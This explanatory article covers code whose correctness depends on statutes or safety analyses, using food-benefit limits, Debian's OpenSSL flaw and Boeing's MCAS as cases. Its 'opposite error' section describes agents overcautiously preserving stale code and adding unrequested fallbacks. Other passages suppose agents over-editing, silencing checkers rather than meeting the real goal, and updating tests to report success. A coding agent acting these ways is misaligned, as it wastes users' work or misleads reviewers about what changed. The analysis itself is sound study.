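# How coding agents can recognize and preserve code whose meaning is fixed by law, policy or safety analysis

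## Code that is correct because of something outside the program

A coding agent is an AI system that uses tools to read, edit and run code. It works in a repository, the folder that holds a project's files and the history of changes to them. When the agent finishes a piece of work, its changes form a diff, a list of the lines it removed and added. On a shared project, the agent or its user then usually opens a pull request, which proposes merging the diff into the main copy and lets other people review it first. Most projects also keep a test suite, a collection of small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected answers.

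Programmers spend a lot of effort on refactoring, which means changing the structure of code while keeping its behaviour the same. They shorten a long function, give a variable a clearer name, or replace two copies of a number with one. Li (2025), in *Agentic Refactoring*, examined 51,412 refactorings by agents in open-source Java projects and found that agents explicitly set out to refactor in 26.1 percent of their commits (saved changes in a repository's history). Renaming a variable was the most frequent operation, at 7.6 percent. Small edits for consistency made up 27.6 percent of the agents' refactorings, slightly more than the 24.4 percent for humans. These counts show that tidying names is routine work for an agent, though they don't measure how many of the edits did harm.

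Tidying code is fairly safe when its correctness depends only on the program itself. A sorting routine is correct if it puts the list in order, and anyone can check that by running it. Load-bearing code, by contrast, is a name, value, check or comment whose correct form depends on something outside the program, so tidying it can make it wrong. The outside document is its governing source, which may be a law, a policy or a safety analysis.

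A tax rate comes from a law. A policy is a rule that an organization makes for itself, often where a law leaves a gap. US food-benefit regulations, for example, let each state apply its own policy on who counts as a separate household in living arrangements the regulations don't cover, as long as it does so consistently (*Certification of Eligible Households* in the eCFR, the online edition of federal agencies' rules). A safety analysis is engineers' reasoning about how a machine could cause harm and what would prevent it. Engineers may set it out in a safety case, a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. If their calculation shows that a pump must stop at 80 degrees, the 80 in the pump's software is right because of that calculation, even though it looks like any other number in the code.

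### The same 130 percent in two statutes

For example, two American food programmes each set an income limit at 130 percent of the federal poverty line, a dollar figure that rises with the number of people it covers. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, formerly food stamps) helps low-income households buy food, and the National School Lunch Program gives free lunches to children from low-income families.

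The SNAP limit is in title 7 of the U.S. Code, section 2014. A household with no elderly or disabled member is ineligible if its gross income exceeds the poverty line "by more than 30 per centum". The subsection that sets this limit doesn't contain the figure 130, though the matching regulation in the eCFR does say 130 percent. The lunch limit is in title 42, section 1758, which sets the guideline for free lunches at 130 percent of the poverty level for the family's size. Neither provision defines its limit by reference to the other, and SNAP limits change each October 1 while lunch limits change each July 1.

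An agent looking for evidence that the 130 percent income limits for free school lunches and food stamps belong together would find some, because the same act set both. According to GAO's *Participation In The National School Lunch Program* (1984), the Omnibus Budget Reconciliation Act of 1981 changed the free-lunch limit from 125 percent of the poverty line plus a standard deduction to 130 percent. A separate title of the act set the 130 percent gross-income limit for food stamps.

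Now imagine a program that screens families for both benefits. Near the top of one file are these lines:

```
SNAP_GROSS_LIMIT = 1.30
FREE_LUNCH_LIMIT = 1.30
```

An agent told to clean up the file sees two constants with the same value and replaces both with `FOOD_INCOME_LIMIT = 1.30`. Every calculation gives the same answer as before, and every test passes. A reviewer who does not know the two statutes will probably think the diff is an improvement.

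Then suppose Congress raises the SNAP limit to 150 percent. Somebody changes the shared constant, which also raises the free-lunch limit. USDA's *SNAP* (2026), the Department of Agriculture's memo on limits from October 2026, gives 130 percent of the poverty line for four people as $3,575 a month, so 150 percent would be $4,125. The software would now award free lunches to a family of four with $3,800 a month, although no lunch law had changed. A test that expects such a family to be refused free lunches would fail, which is some protection if the suite has such a test and the person updating the limit does not mistake the failure for an outdated expectation.

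A third food programme, the Commodity Supplemental Food Program, has already diverged in this way. It serves people aged 60 and over, and in 2019 the Code of Federal Regulations set its income limit for them at 130 percent of the poverty guidelines. The current rule, in eCFR's *Eligibility requirements*, sets it at 150 percent, while SNAP and school lunches are still at 130. A 70-year-old living alone on $1,800 a month is over the 130 percent limit ($1,729) but under the 150 percent limit ($1,995). Code with a single constant for all three programmes would apply the wrong limit to at least one of them.

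Merging dollar amounts, as opposed to percentages, causes errors only at certain times of year. From July to September 2026, the lunch programme used the 2026 poverty figures while SNAP still used the previous year's. For one person, the lunch formula gives $1,729 a month in that period, whereas USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) Fiscal Year (FY) 2026 Income Eligibility Standards* list $1,696. From October to the following June, the two amounts are the same. A test of a merged table of dollar limits would therefore pass with a November date but could fail with an August one.

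Whether equal values should share a constant depends on whether they have the same governing source, and a reader can't tell that from the digits alone. USDA's *Child Nutrition Programs* (2026) provides one set of income guidelines for school lunches, school breakfasts, free milk and several other child-nutrition benefits, all using the same 1.30 multiplier. A shared constant is accurate there, and separate copies would be risky because somebody could update one and forget another.

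### "Household" and "family"

Regulations can also fix the meaning of a name in code, such as "household". For SNAP, a household is a person living alone, a person who lives with others but customarily buys and prepares food separately, or a group who live together and customarily buy and prepare food together. The eCFR also counts some people as one household regardless of how they buy and prepare food, including spouses, and anyone under 22 who lives with a parent. *7 CFR Part 245*, which covers school meals, instead defines a family as a group of people, related or not, "living as one economic unit". It defines "household" as "family" and has a separate entry for "SNAP household".

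Two adult sisters, neither elderly or disabled, live together, and one has a young child. They pool their money for rent and bills and live as one economic unit, but the sister without a child buys and cooks her own food. The mother has $2,500 a month and her sister has $200. The school meals program and SNAP correctly count them differently. For school meals, they are a family of three with $2,700, which is under the limit of $2,960, so the child gets free lunches. For SNAP, the mother and child are a household of two with $2,500, which is over the gross limit of $2,345.

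Suppose the lunch function in the screening program takes a number called `family_size`, and an agent renames it to match `household_size` in the SNAP function. Nobody asked for the rename, so it is also over-editing, which means changing more code than the task needs. The program's output stays the same. But "household" has so far had its SNAP meaning in this repository, so the next programmer or agent to use the lunch function may well pass it 2 when the law requires 3. The function would then apply the income limit for two people, and the child would lose the free lunches.

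In a program that dealt only with school meals, the same rename would be harmless, because the two words are equivalent under the regulation. To judge the edit, an agent needs to look beyond the function to what else the program computes and what the word means under the rules in each place it appears.

### Five ways to lose the meaning

The example shows most of the ways an edit can separate code from the law, policy or safety analysis that governs it. An agent can change a value, merge two values, rename a term, remove a check or delete a citation. The usual safeguard against bad refactoring is functional equivalence, which means that both versions of a program give the same output for every permitted input. A test suite checks this for only some inputs. For each of these edits, it helps to ask whether even a perfect equivalence check would detect it.

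A changed value is the easiest error to catch, but the check has to run over the right inputs. Section 2014 also caps the savings and other assets that a SNAP household may own. The basic cap was $2,000. U.S. Code's *Eligible households* requires a yearly adjustment for inflation, rounded down to the nearest $250, and each adjustment must start from the previous year's unrounded amount. A correct program therefore keeps both a rounded figure to apply and an unrounded one to carry forward. If an agent drops the unrounded figure because it looks redundant, the first year's result is the same. After that, the cap stays at $2,000 until prices rise by 12.5 percent in a single year, because any smaller rise is rounded away. The actual cap has reached $3,000, according to the USDA memo. To expose the error, an equivalence check has to cover a run of years rather than test each year separately.

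Merged values escape even a perfect check. Write the original program as P(x, a, b), where x is a family's data and a and b are the SNAP and lunch limits, and write the merged program as Q(x, c). While both limits are 1.30,

P(x, 1.30, 1.30) = Q(x, 1.30) for every x,

so the two programs are functionally equivalent. If a becomes 1.50 and b stays where it is, no choice of c makes Q agree with P for every family. The merger preserved behaviour across all families and destroyed it across possible laws. A tester could catch this by treating the limits as inputs and moving each one separately. To think of that test, however, the tester has to know that the limits can move separately, and an agent that knew this would not have merged them.

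Tests that use current figures can catch the deletion of a check only if the check already affects the program's output. If an agent deletes the condition that exempts households with an elderly or disabled member from the gross-income test, a single test case with a 70-year-old can reveal it. Section 2014 also bars the income limits for Guam and the U.S. Virgin Islands from exceeding those for the 48 contiguous states, and a program might enforce this with a line that takes the lower of two figures. That line looks like dead code to an agent because the Department of Agriculture currently publishes the same limits for all of these places, so deleting it would not change any output. The statute still requires the cap.

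Renaming a variable normally preserves functional equivalence because the name's meaning does not affect how the program runs, unless the name appears in a report or in a file that other software reads. Deleting a citation also preserves it. A comment such as "7 U.S.C. 2014(c)(2)" beside a constant does not run, so comparing outputs cannot reveal that it is missing. But different citations beside the two 1.30s would have given the agent a reason to keep them separate. A provenance annotation is a record of this kind, attached to code, that identifies its governing source and the date from which it applies. Deleting one breaks nothing immediately, but it makes the other four losses more likely at every later edit.

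### The opposite error

An agent could avoid all five losses by never changing anything it did not understand, but some programmers complain that agents are already too reluctant to change code. *Chesterton's Thicket, an LLM code anti pattern*, by subjunct, describes agents that assume any code they meet is there for a reason. Typically, such an agent adds a fallback to support an "old" feature that the programmer added yesterday and is now trying to replace.

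The title alludes to a parable by G. K. Chesterton, which Farnam Street's *Chesterton's Fence* reproduces. A reformer wants to remove a fence across a road because he sees no use for it. A wiser reformer refuses to let him until he can explain what the fence is for, and then may allow it. According to subjunct, coding agents leave existing code in place but seldom learn what it is for, because they keep no memory of why anyone built it. Each new constraint, important or not, therefore looks critical to the next agent, which preserves it and builds around it. The constraints accumulate, and finding out which of them matter takes "an obscene amount of work". subjunct thinks large organizations have long had the same problem, though it develops more slowly there.

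This is one programmer's observation, with no counts behind it, but the mechanism is believable. It matters particularly for legal code because rules expire. In 2019 the regulation for the Commodity Supplemental Food Program still had provisions for women, infants and children who had been receiving its benefits continuously since February 6, 2014. One provision required the state to count an unborn child as a household member. The current rule admits only people aged 60 and over, so code for pregnant participants that was needed in 2019 is now unnecessary, unless the software must still recompute old cases.

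Like that code, the line that caps the limits for Guam is an odd condition that no current applicant triggers. An agent acting on habit would keep both if it were cautious, or delete both if it preferred tidy code. Chesterton's rule permits removal once somebody knows the purpose, so it supports neither habit. The purpose of load-bearing code is written down in the governing source, so an agent that can find and read section 2014 and the current food-programme rule has grounds to keep the cap and delete the provisions for pregnancy.

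## Debian's OpenSSL package: two lines removed to silence a warning

Chesterton's rule only helps if the person who asks about a fence gets the right answer. In May 2006 Kurt Roeckx, who maintained Debian's OpenSSL package, asked about two lines of code before removing them and got a wrong answer.

Debian is a free operating system based on Linux, and Ubuntu derives from it. Its maintainers package programs written by other ("upstream") projects, sometimes changing them first. OpenSSL is a library of encryption routines that web servers and remote-login programs use to make secret keys. Outsiders must not be able to guess these keys, so OpenSSL contains a random number generator. Roeckx's edit left that generator with almost nothing random to work from, a fault catalogued as CVE-2008-0166. Debian's security advisory of 13 May 2008, *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator*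 (Weimer, 2008), urged users to replace every key they had made with the affected versions.

### Two identical lines

A program can't create unpredictability by itself, so it has to collect some from outside. OpenSSL keeps what it collects in a pool, an area of memory that starts as all zeros. The function RAND_add mixes new data into the pool with a hash, a calculation that scrambles its input so that every bit affects the result. The most important data comes from /dev/random, where the operating system supplies bytes based on unpredictable events such as the timing of hardware signals. The function RAND_bytes draws random bytes from the pool when a program makes a key.

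Both functions contained the same statement, `MD_Update(&m,buf,j);`. It stood alone at line 247 and between the preprocessor directives `#ifndef PURIFY` and `#endif` at line 467 (Edge, 2008, *Debian vulnerability has widespread effects*).

The statement adds the contents of `buf`, a block of memory, to the hash. At line 247, inside RAND_add, `buf` holds the new data for the pool. At line 467, inside RAND_bytes, `buf` is where the function will write random bytes for its caller, and it often holds only data left over from earlier use of that memory. OpenSSL mixed in this leftover data because a little extra unpredictability could do no harm. Leaving it out makes almost no difference, and the developers had already made it optional. The `#ifndef PURIFY` tells the compiler to skip line 467 when OpenSSL is built with a setting named after Purify, a commercial memory checker.

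Reading memory before writing to it is usually a bug, and Valgrind, another memory checker, reports it. Line 467 did this so often that people who ran Valgrind on their own programs got many warnings about OpenSSL. Line 247 could also cause a warning, though rarely. *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco* (Cox, 2008) describes code that reads up to 100 bytes from /dev/random and then passes the whole 100-byte buffer to RAND_add, even if fewer bytes arrived.

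Roeckx commented out both lines. After that, as Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues (2009), in *When Private Keys are Public*, explain, RAND_add mixed in the length of the new data but not the data. If S is the pool, b the new data and l its length, the update

S ← f(S, b, l) became S ← f(S, l).

The lengths and order of the calls depend mostly on the program, so anyone with a copy of it could work out S. The only input that still varied much from run to run was the process ID, the number the operating system gives each running program. RAND_bytes mixes it in so that if a program splits into two copies with identical pools, they don't produce identical "random" numbers. A process ID is enough for this, but it isn't secret.

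### What the maintainer asked

Richard Kettlewell filed the Debian bug report on 19 April 2006 under the title "valgrind-clean the RNG" (random number generator). According to Cox, someone who filed one of the original Valgrind reports had a correct fix. The maintainer argued that several callers passed uninitialised memory, so the bug had to be in RAND_add itself.

On 1 May Roeckx wrote to openssl-dev, the upstream mailing list. He quoted the two lines and said commenting them out looked like the best option, but that he had "no idea what effect this really has on the RNG". The only effect he could see was that the pool might receive less entropy, a measure of unpredictability. He did not say which functions the lines were in.

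Two people gave substantive replies within twelve hours. The first, who had an openssl.org address, thought uninitialised data contained "not much" entropy and wrote, "If it helps with debugging, I'm in favor of removing them." The second also supported removal. He had built OpenSSL with the PURIFY setting and had seen no warnings about OpenSSL's code. That setting drops only line 467, so line 467 was probably causing the flood of warnings by itself, and his result was a reason to keep line 247.

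A commenter on Cox's post objected that "if it helps with debugging" is not permission to ship the change to every user. Cox had read the thread as a discussion of the production code, but he accepted that it could have been about temporary changes. He thinks a real code review, with the old and new files side by side, would probably have exposed the mistake.

Tim Hudson's *The actual change* (2008), posted in Debian's bug log the day after the advisory, gives a reason to doubt that a diff alone would have been enough. Hudson, whose name appears in the source file's copyright notice, already knew that the patch was a serious security problem, but he still missed the difference between the two places on his first reading. He saw it only after he found the whole file and looked at the code around each line.

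Ben Laurie of the OpenSSL team was less forgiving, writing in *The perils of security tools* that the team would have laughed at the patch if Debian had sent it upstream. He advised, "never fix a bug you don't understand". But Roeckx knew he didn't understand the code, which is why he asked. Laurie's advice doesn't help someone who asks and then hears from an apparent expert that the change is fine.

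### How few keys remained

Process IDs on Linux systems at the time normally ran from 1 to 32,767. The generator could therefore produce only 32,767 keys of a given type and size on one kind of machine with one configuration.

An attacker who does not know the machine has to try a few more. Yilek and colleagues allowed for three processor types and three conditions of a file called .rnd, in which OpenSSL stores random data between runs:

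32,768 × 3 × 3 = 294,912 keys of each size.

That is about 2 to the power 18. A generator that starts from 128 unpredictable bits has 2 to the power 128 possible starting states, roughly a 3 followed by 38 zeros. Yilek and colleagues estimated that generating the whole weak set takes hours to days. An attacker can then find a server's private key by looking up its public key in the list. The .rnd file was meant to add randomness, but the faulty generator ignored its contents, so all files of the same length gave the same keys.

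If process IDs were evenly spread, about 214 keys made under the same conditions would give a 50% chance that two were identical, but in practice the IDs clustered. In *I discovered the Debian OpenSSL bug* (2024), a system administrator recalls setting up virtual servers for a marketing company in 2007 with a script that installed the remote-login software almost immediately. Nearly the same number of programs had run by that point each time, so more than half of the new servers had the same key.

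### Why nothing caught it

The edited program still compiled, and Valgrind's warnings stopped. The output would also have passed a statistical test, because the hash turned even a predictable pool into bytes that looked random. But another process, perhaps on another computer, could produce the same bytes. Cox couldn't think of a plausible test that would have found the problem.

OpenSSL had a safeguard against this kind of failure. Möller, in *Precautions against using the PRNG uninitialized*, had made RAND_bytes report whether the generator had received enough entropy. OpenSSL could not measure entropy, so it kept a running total of the amounts that callers of RAND_add declared. The edit kept the callers' data out of the generator, but OpenSSL still added the declared amounts to the total, so the generator continued to report that it was properly seeded.

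The process ID also helped hide the fault. Cox argues that somebody would have noticed much sooner if the generator had produced exactly the same output every time. A later commenter on his post suggested generating 100,000 keys and looking for patterns. That would have exposed the fault, because 100,000 separate runs must repeat some process IDs. A few hundred consecutive runs on one machine probably would not have exposed it, since Linux normally assigns process IDs in order and repeats them only after reaching the limit.

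Another test takes less work, though designing it requires some knowledge of the code. It starts the generator twice with different seed data of the same length, makes the system report the same process ID both times, and checks that the outputs differ. The faulty version would have produced identical outputs. This is the same method as changing the SNAP and school-lunch limits separately.

The administrator with the duplicate keys came close to finding the fault in 2007. He tried to reproduce the duplication, but each time he looked around the system first or edited his script, which changed the process ID and so the key. He gave up, replaced the duplicates and did not report them. Luciano Bello, whom the advisory credits with the discovery, found the fault by accident. In a chat that one of Cox's commenters quotes, he said he had needed a lot of prime numbers and some of them kept repeating.

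Debian's records imply that the fault lasted either two years or just under twenty months. The bug tracker entry *marked as done (valgrind-clean the RNG)* (2006) lists the Valgrind report as fixed in version 0.9.8b-1 in May 2006, while the advisory lists 0.9.8c-1, uploaded on 17 September 2006, as the first vulnerable version.

Fixing the package did not replace the weak keys it had already generated. In their survey of more than 50,000 web servers, Yilek and colleagues found 751 with weak keys, and 30 percent of the servers vulnerable at the start were still vulnerable almost six months later. Heninger (2017), in *Random number generation done wrong*, cites a count of 31,111 remote-login servers that still had weak Debian keys in 2013.

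### A warning treated as the goal

Wanting to quiet Valgrind was reasonable, since thousands of warnings about OpenSSL could hide a real bug in someone's own program. But the absence of warnings was a poor measure of success, because good and bad edits could both remove them. Roeckx could have used the PURIFY setting, changed the callers to pass only the bytes they had read, or marked the memory as acceptable with an instruction that Valgrind provides. Any of these could have reduced the warnings without depriving the random number generator of entropy.

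Coding agents often run a checker, edit the code and rerun the checker until the complaints stop. If an agent is told only to "fix the Valgrind warnings", Roeckx's edit succeeds completely, and it is the shortest edit that does. An instruction that states the purpose, such as "make Valgrind usable on programs that call OpenSSL, without weakening the keys", at least gives the agent something else to check.

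The bad edit looked safe because one copy of the statement already had a switch for turning it off, which suggested that the other copy was optional too. An agent looking for duplicate or redundant code could make the same mistake, much as it could with the two 1.30s. But it can search for every caller of a function more easily than a busy maintainer can. A search for the callers of RAND_add would have turned up the code that reads /dev/random, which shows what line 247 was for. If the agent still needs to ask a person, it can include that caller with the question, whereas Roeckx's correspondents saw only the lines themselves.

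Weimer (2008), in *The perils of security tools*, points out that no comment beside the code explained this use of uninitialised memory, although the manual page for a related function mentioned it. Young's *crypto/rand/md_rand.c* did contain a useful clue, a comment near the top of the RAND_add code that lists "the new key data" among the inputs to the hash. Debian's edit made this untrue, but nobody changed the comment. Debian's copy had a new comment at both edited places, "Don't add uninitialised data." At line 247 this was misleading, because the edit had stopped OpenSSL from adding any data at all, and it gave the next reader a plausible reason to leave the fault in place.

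OpenSSL's developers later used a comment in capitals above the important call to tell readers not to remove it, and noted that Valgrind might issue a warning. A later patch by Debian (2010) disables only the harmless line, which by then had its own explanation beside it.

### A security requirement is not a statute

Line 247 was load-bearing code, but its governing source was a security requirement that an attacker must not be able to guess what goes into the pool. A competent cryptographer can work that out from the function's purpose alone. The same is not true of a food programme's income limit, which Congress could have set at 125 or 150 percent of the poverty line instead of 130. Security requirements also recur across software, which makes automatic protection of security checks more practical than a general tool for protecting benefit rules. However, an agent can follow a citation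 to a statute, and there was no single paragraph Roeckx could have read to find the requirement behind line 247.

Unlike merging the food-benefit limits, Debian's edit changed the program's behaviour immediately, so a sufficiently good equivalence test could have caught it on the first day.

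## The Boeing 737 MAX: a control limit changed after the safety analysis

In March 2016 Boeing changed the flight software of its new 737 MAX to let it move part of the tail about four times as far as before. Boeing's safety analysis still described the old design. An equivalence test would not have caught this mismatch, because it would only have confirmed that the behaviour had changed as the engineers intended.

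The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. When a sensor reported a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), MCAS pushed the plane's nose down by turning the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Boeing first added MCAS so that the plane's handling in tight, high-speed turns would meet the rules of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia, and on 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after leaving Addis Ababa. The crashes killed 346 people. On both flights a false sensor reading had set off MCAS repeatedly.

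### A limit as a premise

An aircraft maker's nearest equivalent of a safety case is a system safety assessment. Engineers list the ways a function can fail, rate how harmful each failure would be, and argue that the worst ones are sufficiently unlikely. The ratings include major, hazardous and catastrophic, and more severe ratings require stronger evidence. The argument relies on stated numbers, such as how far the software can move the stabilizer and how soon a pilot will react, so a limit in the code is also a premise in the argument. If an engineer changes that limit, the code may work as intended while the argument no longer supports its conclusion.

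Several premises of the MCAS assessment appear in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine other countries' and regions' aviation authorities. One premise concerned rarity. Boeing rated an MCAS failure as hazardous in certain flight conditions, so its probability there could be at most 10⁻⁷, or one in ten million. Boeing put the chance of the plane being in those conditions at 10⁻³. The system itself could then fail with a probability of 10⁻⁴, because

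10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷.

The team objected that the 10⁻³ came from guidance on choosing flight tests and was not meant for this calculation.

Boeing also assumed that a pilot would respond correctly within four seconds, taking one second to notice the problem and three to act. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so an unwanted movement would reach 1.08 degrees in that time, which Boeing expected a pilot to overcome. The response times came from FAA guidance, and the team found no studies supporting them.

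How much the four seconds matter depends on the limit. Suppose MCAS activates once by mistake, its limit is L degrees, and the pilot takes t seconds to respond. Then

movement = the smaller of L and 0.27 × t.

With a limit of 0.6 degrees, the stabilizer stops after 2.2 seconds, so it moves the same amount whether the pilot responds in four seconds or ten. With a limit of 2.5 degrees, it can keep moving for 9.3 seconds, so it moves 1.08 degrees if the pilot responds in four seconds and the full 2.5 if the pilot takes ten. If the stabilizer moved at the same speed in both designs, raising the limit made the safety argument depend on a quick response, even though nobody had changed the four-second figure.

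Boeing already had evidence that pilots could respond slowly. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes simulator tests from 2012 in which the stabilizer kept moving until the pilot stopped it. One pilot reacted in about four seconds, with help from a colleague. The other took more than ten seconds and found the result catastrophic, a rating the FAA reserves for failures likely to kill several people or the crew. An engineer asked whether Boeing should adopt that rating, on the assumption that some pilots would be too slow. Boeing kept the hazardous rating and repeated the ten-second result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018.

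### What Boeing reassessed

MCAS originally worked only at high speed and could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. After test pilots found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review traced the change through successive revisions of the software's requirements. Revision C had a lookup table with values for high speeds only. Revision D added values for low speeds, and the FAA certified the plane with Revision E. Boeing's analysis of single and multiple failures used Revision C, and its system safety assessment did not go beyond that revision. The team found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the later revisions.

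Boeing saw no need to revise the assessment when it added low speeds, because it considered high speed the critical case. The same stabilizer movement does have less effect at lower speed, but the movement was now four times as large, and only calculation or testing could show whether low speed was still the milder case. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, Indonesia's accident investigators found that Boeing's simulator tests had not included the full 2.5 degrees at low speed or repeated activations.

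The original hazard rating also reduced the amount of checking. AirInsight quotes the Indonesian investigators' finding that Boeing rated unintended MCAS movement in normal flight as "Major", which did not require a more rigorous analysis. For sensor failures, Boeing had analysed only a worst case, in which one angle-of-attack sensor stopped working and the other gave false readings. It already rated that combination as catastrophic, so it didn't update the analysis when it added MCAS. But MCAS used one sensor at a time, so a simpler failure became much more dangerous because a single false reading could now move the stabilizer.

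Boeing's engineers discussed some of these dangers. In December 2015, one asked whether a single sensor failure could affect MCAS. In June 2016, after the redesign, a test pilot found MCAS working against his attempts to adjust the stabilizer. When asked about this, an engineer replied that he did not think it was a safety issue, "other than the pilot could fight the MCAS input" and end up with the stabilizer far out of position. Another engineer asked about faulty sensor data, and a colleague wrongly answered that MCAS would shut down immediately.

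At a meeting on 22 June, Boeing concluded that other systems would also react to a faulty sensor, that MCAS was "small in comparison", and that it didn't need to be redesigned. Boeing also decided that several false activations would be no worse than one, because the crew would return the stabilizer to its proper position after each. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing had recorded this reasoning in an email about the meeting but not in the formal certification documents.

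The limit applied to each activation separately, so two uncorrected activations could move the stabilizer 5 degrees in the new design, compared with 1.2 degrees in the old one. In a simulator, Indonesian investigators found that the control column became too heavy to move after two uncorrected activations. MCAS activated more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight and four times on the Ethiopian one.

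### Who knew about the new limit

Two senior managers approved the redesign on the morning of 30 March 2016. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, arguing that it operated far outside normal flight. The official, who didn't know about the redesign, agreed. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether the technical pilot knew.

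Boeing told the committee that it had informed the FAA and foreign regulators of the expansion to low speeds "on numerous occasions", and that FAA staff had observed the new version during certification flights. The committee accepted that some communications had included the new operating range. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to describe it. It concluded that the documents Boeing submitted would not have made FAA technical staff aware of key details, including the limits on what MCAS could do.

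These accounts are compatible, because somebody can learn in a briefing that MCAS now works at low speed, or watch it do so, without learning that the safety assessment assumes a smaller movement. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, told the committee that he had approved MCAS without knowing that it used a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond. He argued that the plane was safe because Boeing had followed the certification process.

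The FAA reviewed the MCAS documents after the Lion Air crash. Its draft report criticized their traceability and found that an independent reviewer could not have understood the whole system from the safety assessment alone, but it identified no breach of the rules. This weakens Teal's defence, because a company could apparently comply with the process and still leave its reviewers unable to follow the argument.

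### The limit was not the only cause

A smaller limit might have given the pilots more time, but MCAS would still have relied on one sensor and could still have activated repeatedly. The FAA's *737 RTS Summary* (2022), on returning the plane to service, treats both problems as separate safety issues. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed a series of technical assumptions, poor disclosure by Boeing and weak oversight by the FAA, rather than a single cause.

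The faulty sensor on the Lion Air plane was a refurbished part with the wrong calibration, and an alert that could have shown that the two sensors disagreed did not work. The Indonesian investigators also criticized Lion Air's manuals and its handling of hazard reports. Updating the outdated safety analysis would have given engineers a chance to find several of these problems before the plane carried passengers. An engineer revising it for the 2.5-degree limit would have had reason to ask what could trigger the movement, and how often.

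### Tracing a hazard to a line of code

The standard engineering remedy is traceability, which means recording the links from each hazard to the requirement that controls it, the code that implements the requirement, and the test that checks it. For a simplified MCAS, the hazard might be a false activation that the pilot can't overcome. The requirement would limit each stabilizer movement to 0.6 degrees, the code would contain that number, and a test would confirm that the stabilizer stops there. Anyone who wants to change the number can follow the links back to the hazard.

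Safety standards make part of this compulsory for electronics in road vehicles (ISO 26262), software in aircraft (DO-178C) and medical-device software (IEC 62304). According to *ReqToCode* (Schlathölter, 2026), developers in these fields must be able to trace every requirement to its implementation and verification, and must show auditors the links.

Companies usually keep the links in a spreadsheet or requirements database outside the code. A programmer can then rename, split or delete a function without a warning from the database, and someone else can change a requirement without changing the code. People have to repair the table by hand, usually when they are under pressure to do something else. Schlathölter cites a survey of practitioners in which 80 percent named cost as the main barrier to traceability. An outdated table can do more harm than no table, because it directs readers to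 the wrong code while appearing reliable.

At Boeing, the gap was between the requirements and the safety assessment. The MCAS requirements had reached Revision E while the safety assessment stayed at Revision C. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's findings do not suggest that the code departed from its requirements, so a table linking requirements to code could have been correct in every row without revealing the gap. The review also found that not all requirements were traceable and that Boeing managed its assumptions separately from them, in documents called coordination sheets. It found no obvious process for checking that the assumptions stayed valid as the design developed.

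The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) describes how Boeing later addressed this problem. After a meeting with the board in September 2019, Boeing wrote a document explaining how its hazard assessments for the whole airplane and for individual systems fit together, and how it used its analysis of single and multiple failures to check them.

### Requirements that the compiler can check

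Schlathölter proposes ReqToCode, which keeps the links inside the code. A generator reads the requirements from the project's database and turns each one into a small piece of code called a Traceable. In Java, for instance, requirement SWR-101, titled "Validate sensor range on input", becomes the constant `SWR_101_VALIDATE_SENSOR_RANGE_ON_INPUT`. The constant also carries information such as whether the requirement is approved. The generator submits its output as a pull request, and later runs overwrite any manual changes to the generated code.

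Programmers then use an annotation, a label that the compiler reads, to attach the constant to the function that implements the requirement and to the tests that verify it. If an annotation refers to a constant that does not exist, the compiler reports an error and the program can't be built, whereas a misspelled or deleted identifier in an ordinary comment can go unnoticed for years.

Requirements are seldom dropped suddenly, so a Traceable passes through three stages. While it is active, code that refers to it compiles normally. When the requirement is being phased out, the generator marks the Traceable as deprecated, and the compiler warns wherever code still uses it. After a grace period, the generator removes the Traceable, and every remaining reference breaks the build. Somebody then has to delete the reference, point it to another requirement, or challenge the removal.

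The tool responds less strongly to a changed requirement than to a removed one. In Schlathölter's example, SWR-101 changed on 18 February to cover the sensor's unit as well as its range, but the last commit to the matching code was on 29 January. The tool compares the dates and flags the code for review, but the build succeeds because the identifier is the same. His Java naming scheme seems to imply a different result, because the constant's name includes the requirement's title. A new title would produce a new name, and references to the old name would fail unless the generator kept both.

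Reformatting can also make the date comparison unreliable. If an agent reformats the function on 20 February, the code becomes newer than the requirement. The tool can then report that the code changed and the requirement did not, but it would report the same thing if a programmer had carefully implemented the new rule that day. Agents that often tidy code would trigger many such reports.

Schlathölter's evidence for ReqToCode is a working implementation, Ariadne, which generates Java, C and C++ and which he uses to trace Ariadne's own requirements. This shows that the method can run on a real project, but he offers no experiment that measures whether it prevents errors or saves work. The implementation also does not establish how many broken links a team should expect, or how agents behave when they encounter one.

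Schlathölter says that a valid link doesn't prove the code correct, since a programmer can attach SWR-101 to a function that never checks the sensor's range. He also lists as a limitation that the build can't detect a link nobody added. This conflicts with his statement, about AI-written code, that code without a valid Traceable reference fails to build. The build fails on an invalid reference but not on a missing one, so an agent could delete an annotation as clutter and still get a successful build. The tool can count the references to each requirement, so a project could add a rule that rejects any change that reduces the count to zero.

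### An agent raises the limit

Suppose a coding agent is working on a simplified version of MCAS and gets the instruction "Flight tests show too little movement at low speed. Raise the limit to 2.5 degrees." With no link, it finds this:

```
static final double MAX_MOVE_DEG = 0.6;
```

A test may also check for 0.6. The agent has been told to change the limit, so it updates both numbers and reports that all tests pass. Searching the repository for 0.6 will not find a safety assessment stored elsewhere.

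A comment gives the agent more to work with:

```
// Hazard analysis HA-7, revision C, assumes at most 0.6 degrees.
static final double MAX_MOVE_DEG = 0.6;
```

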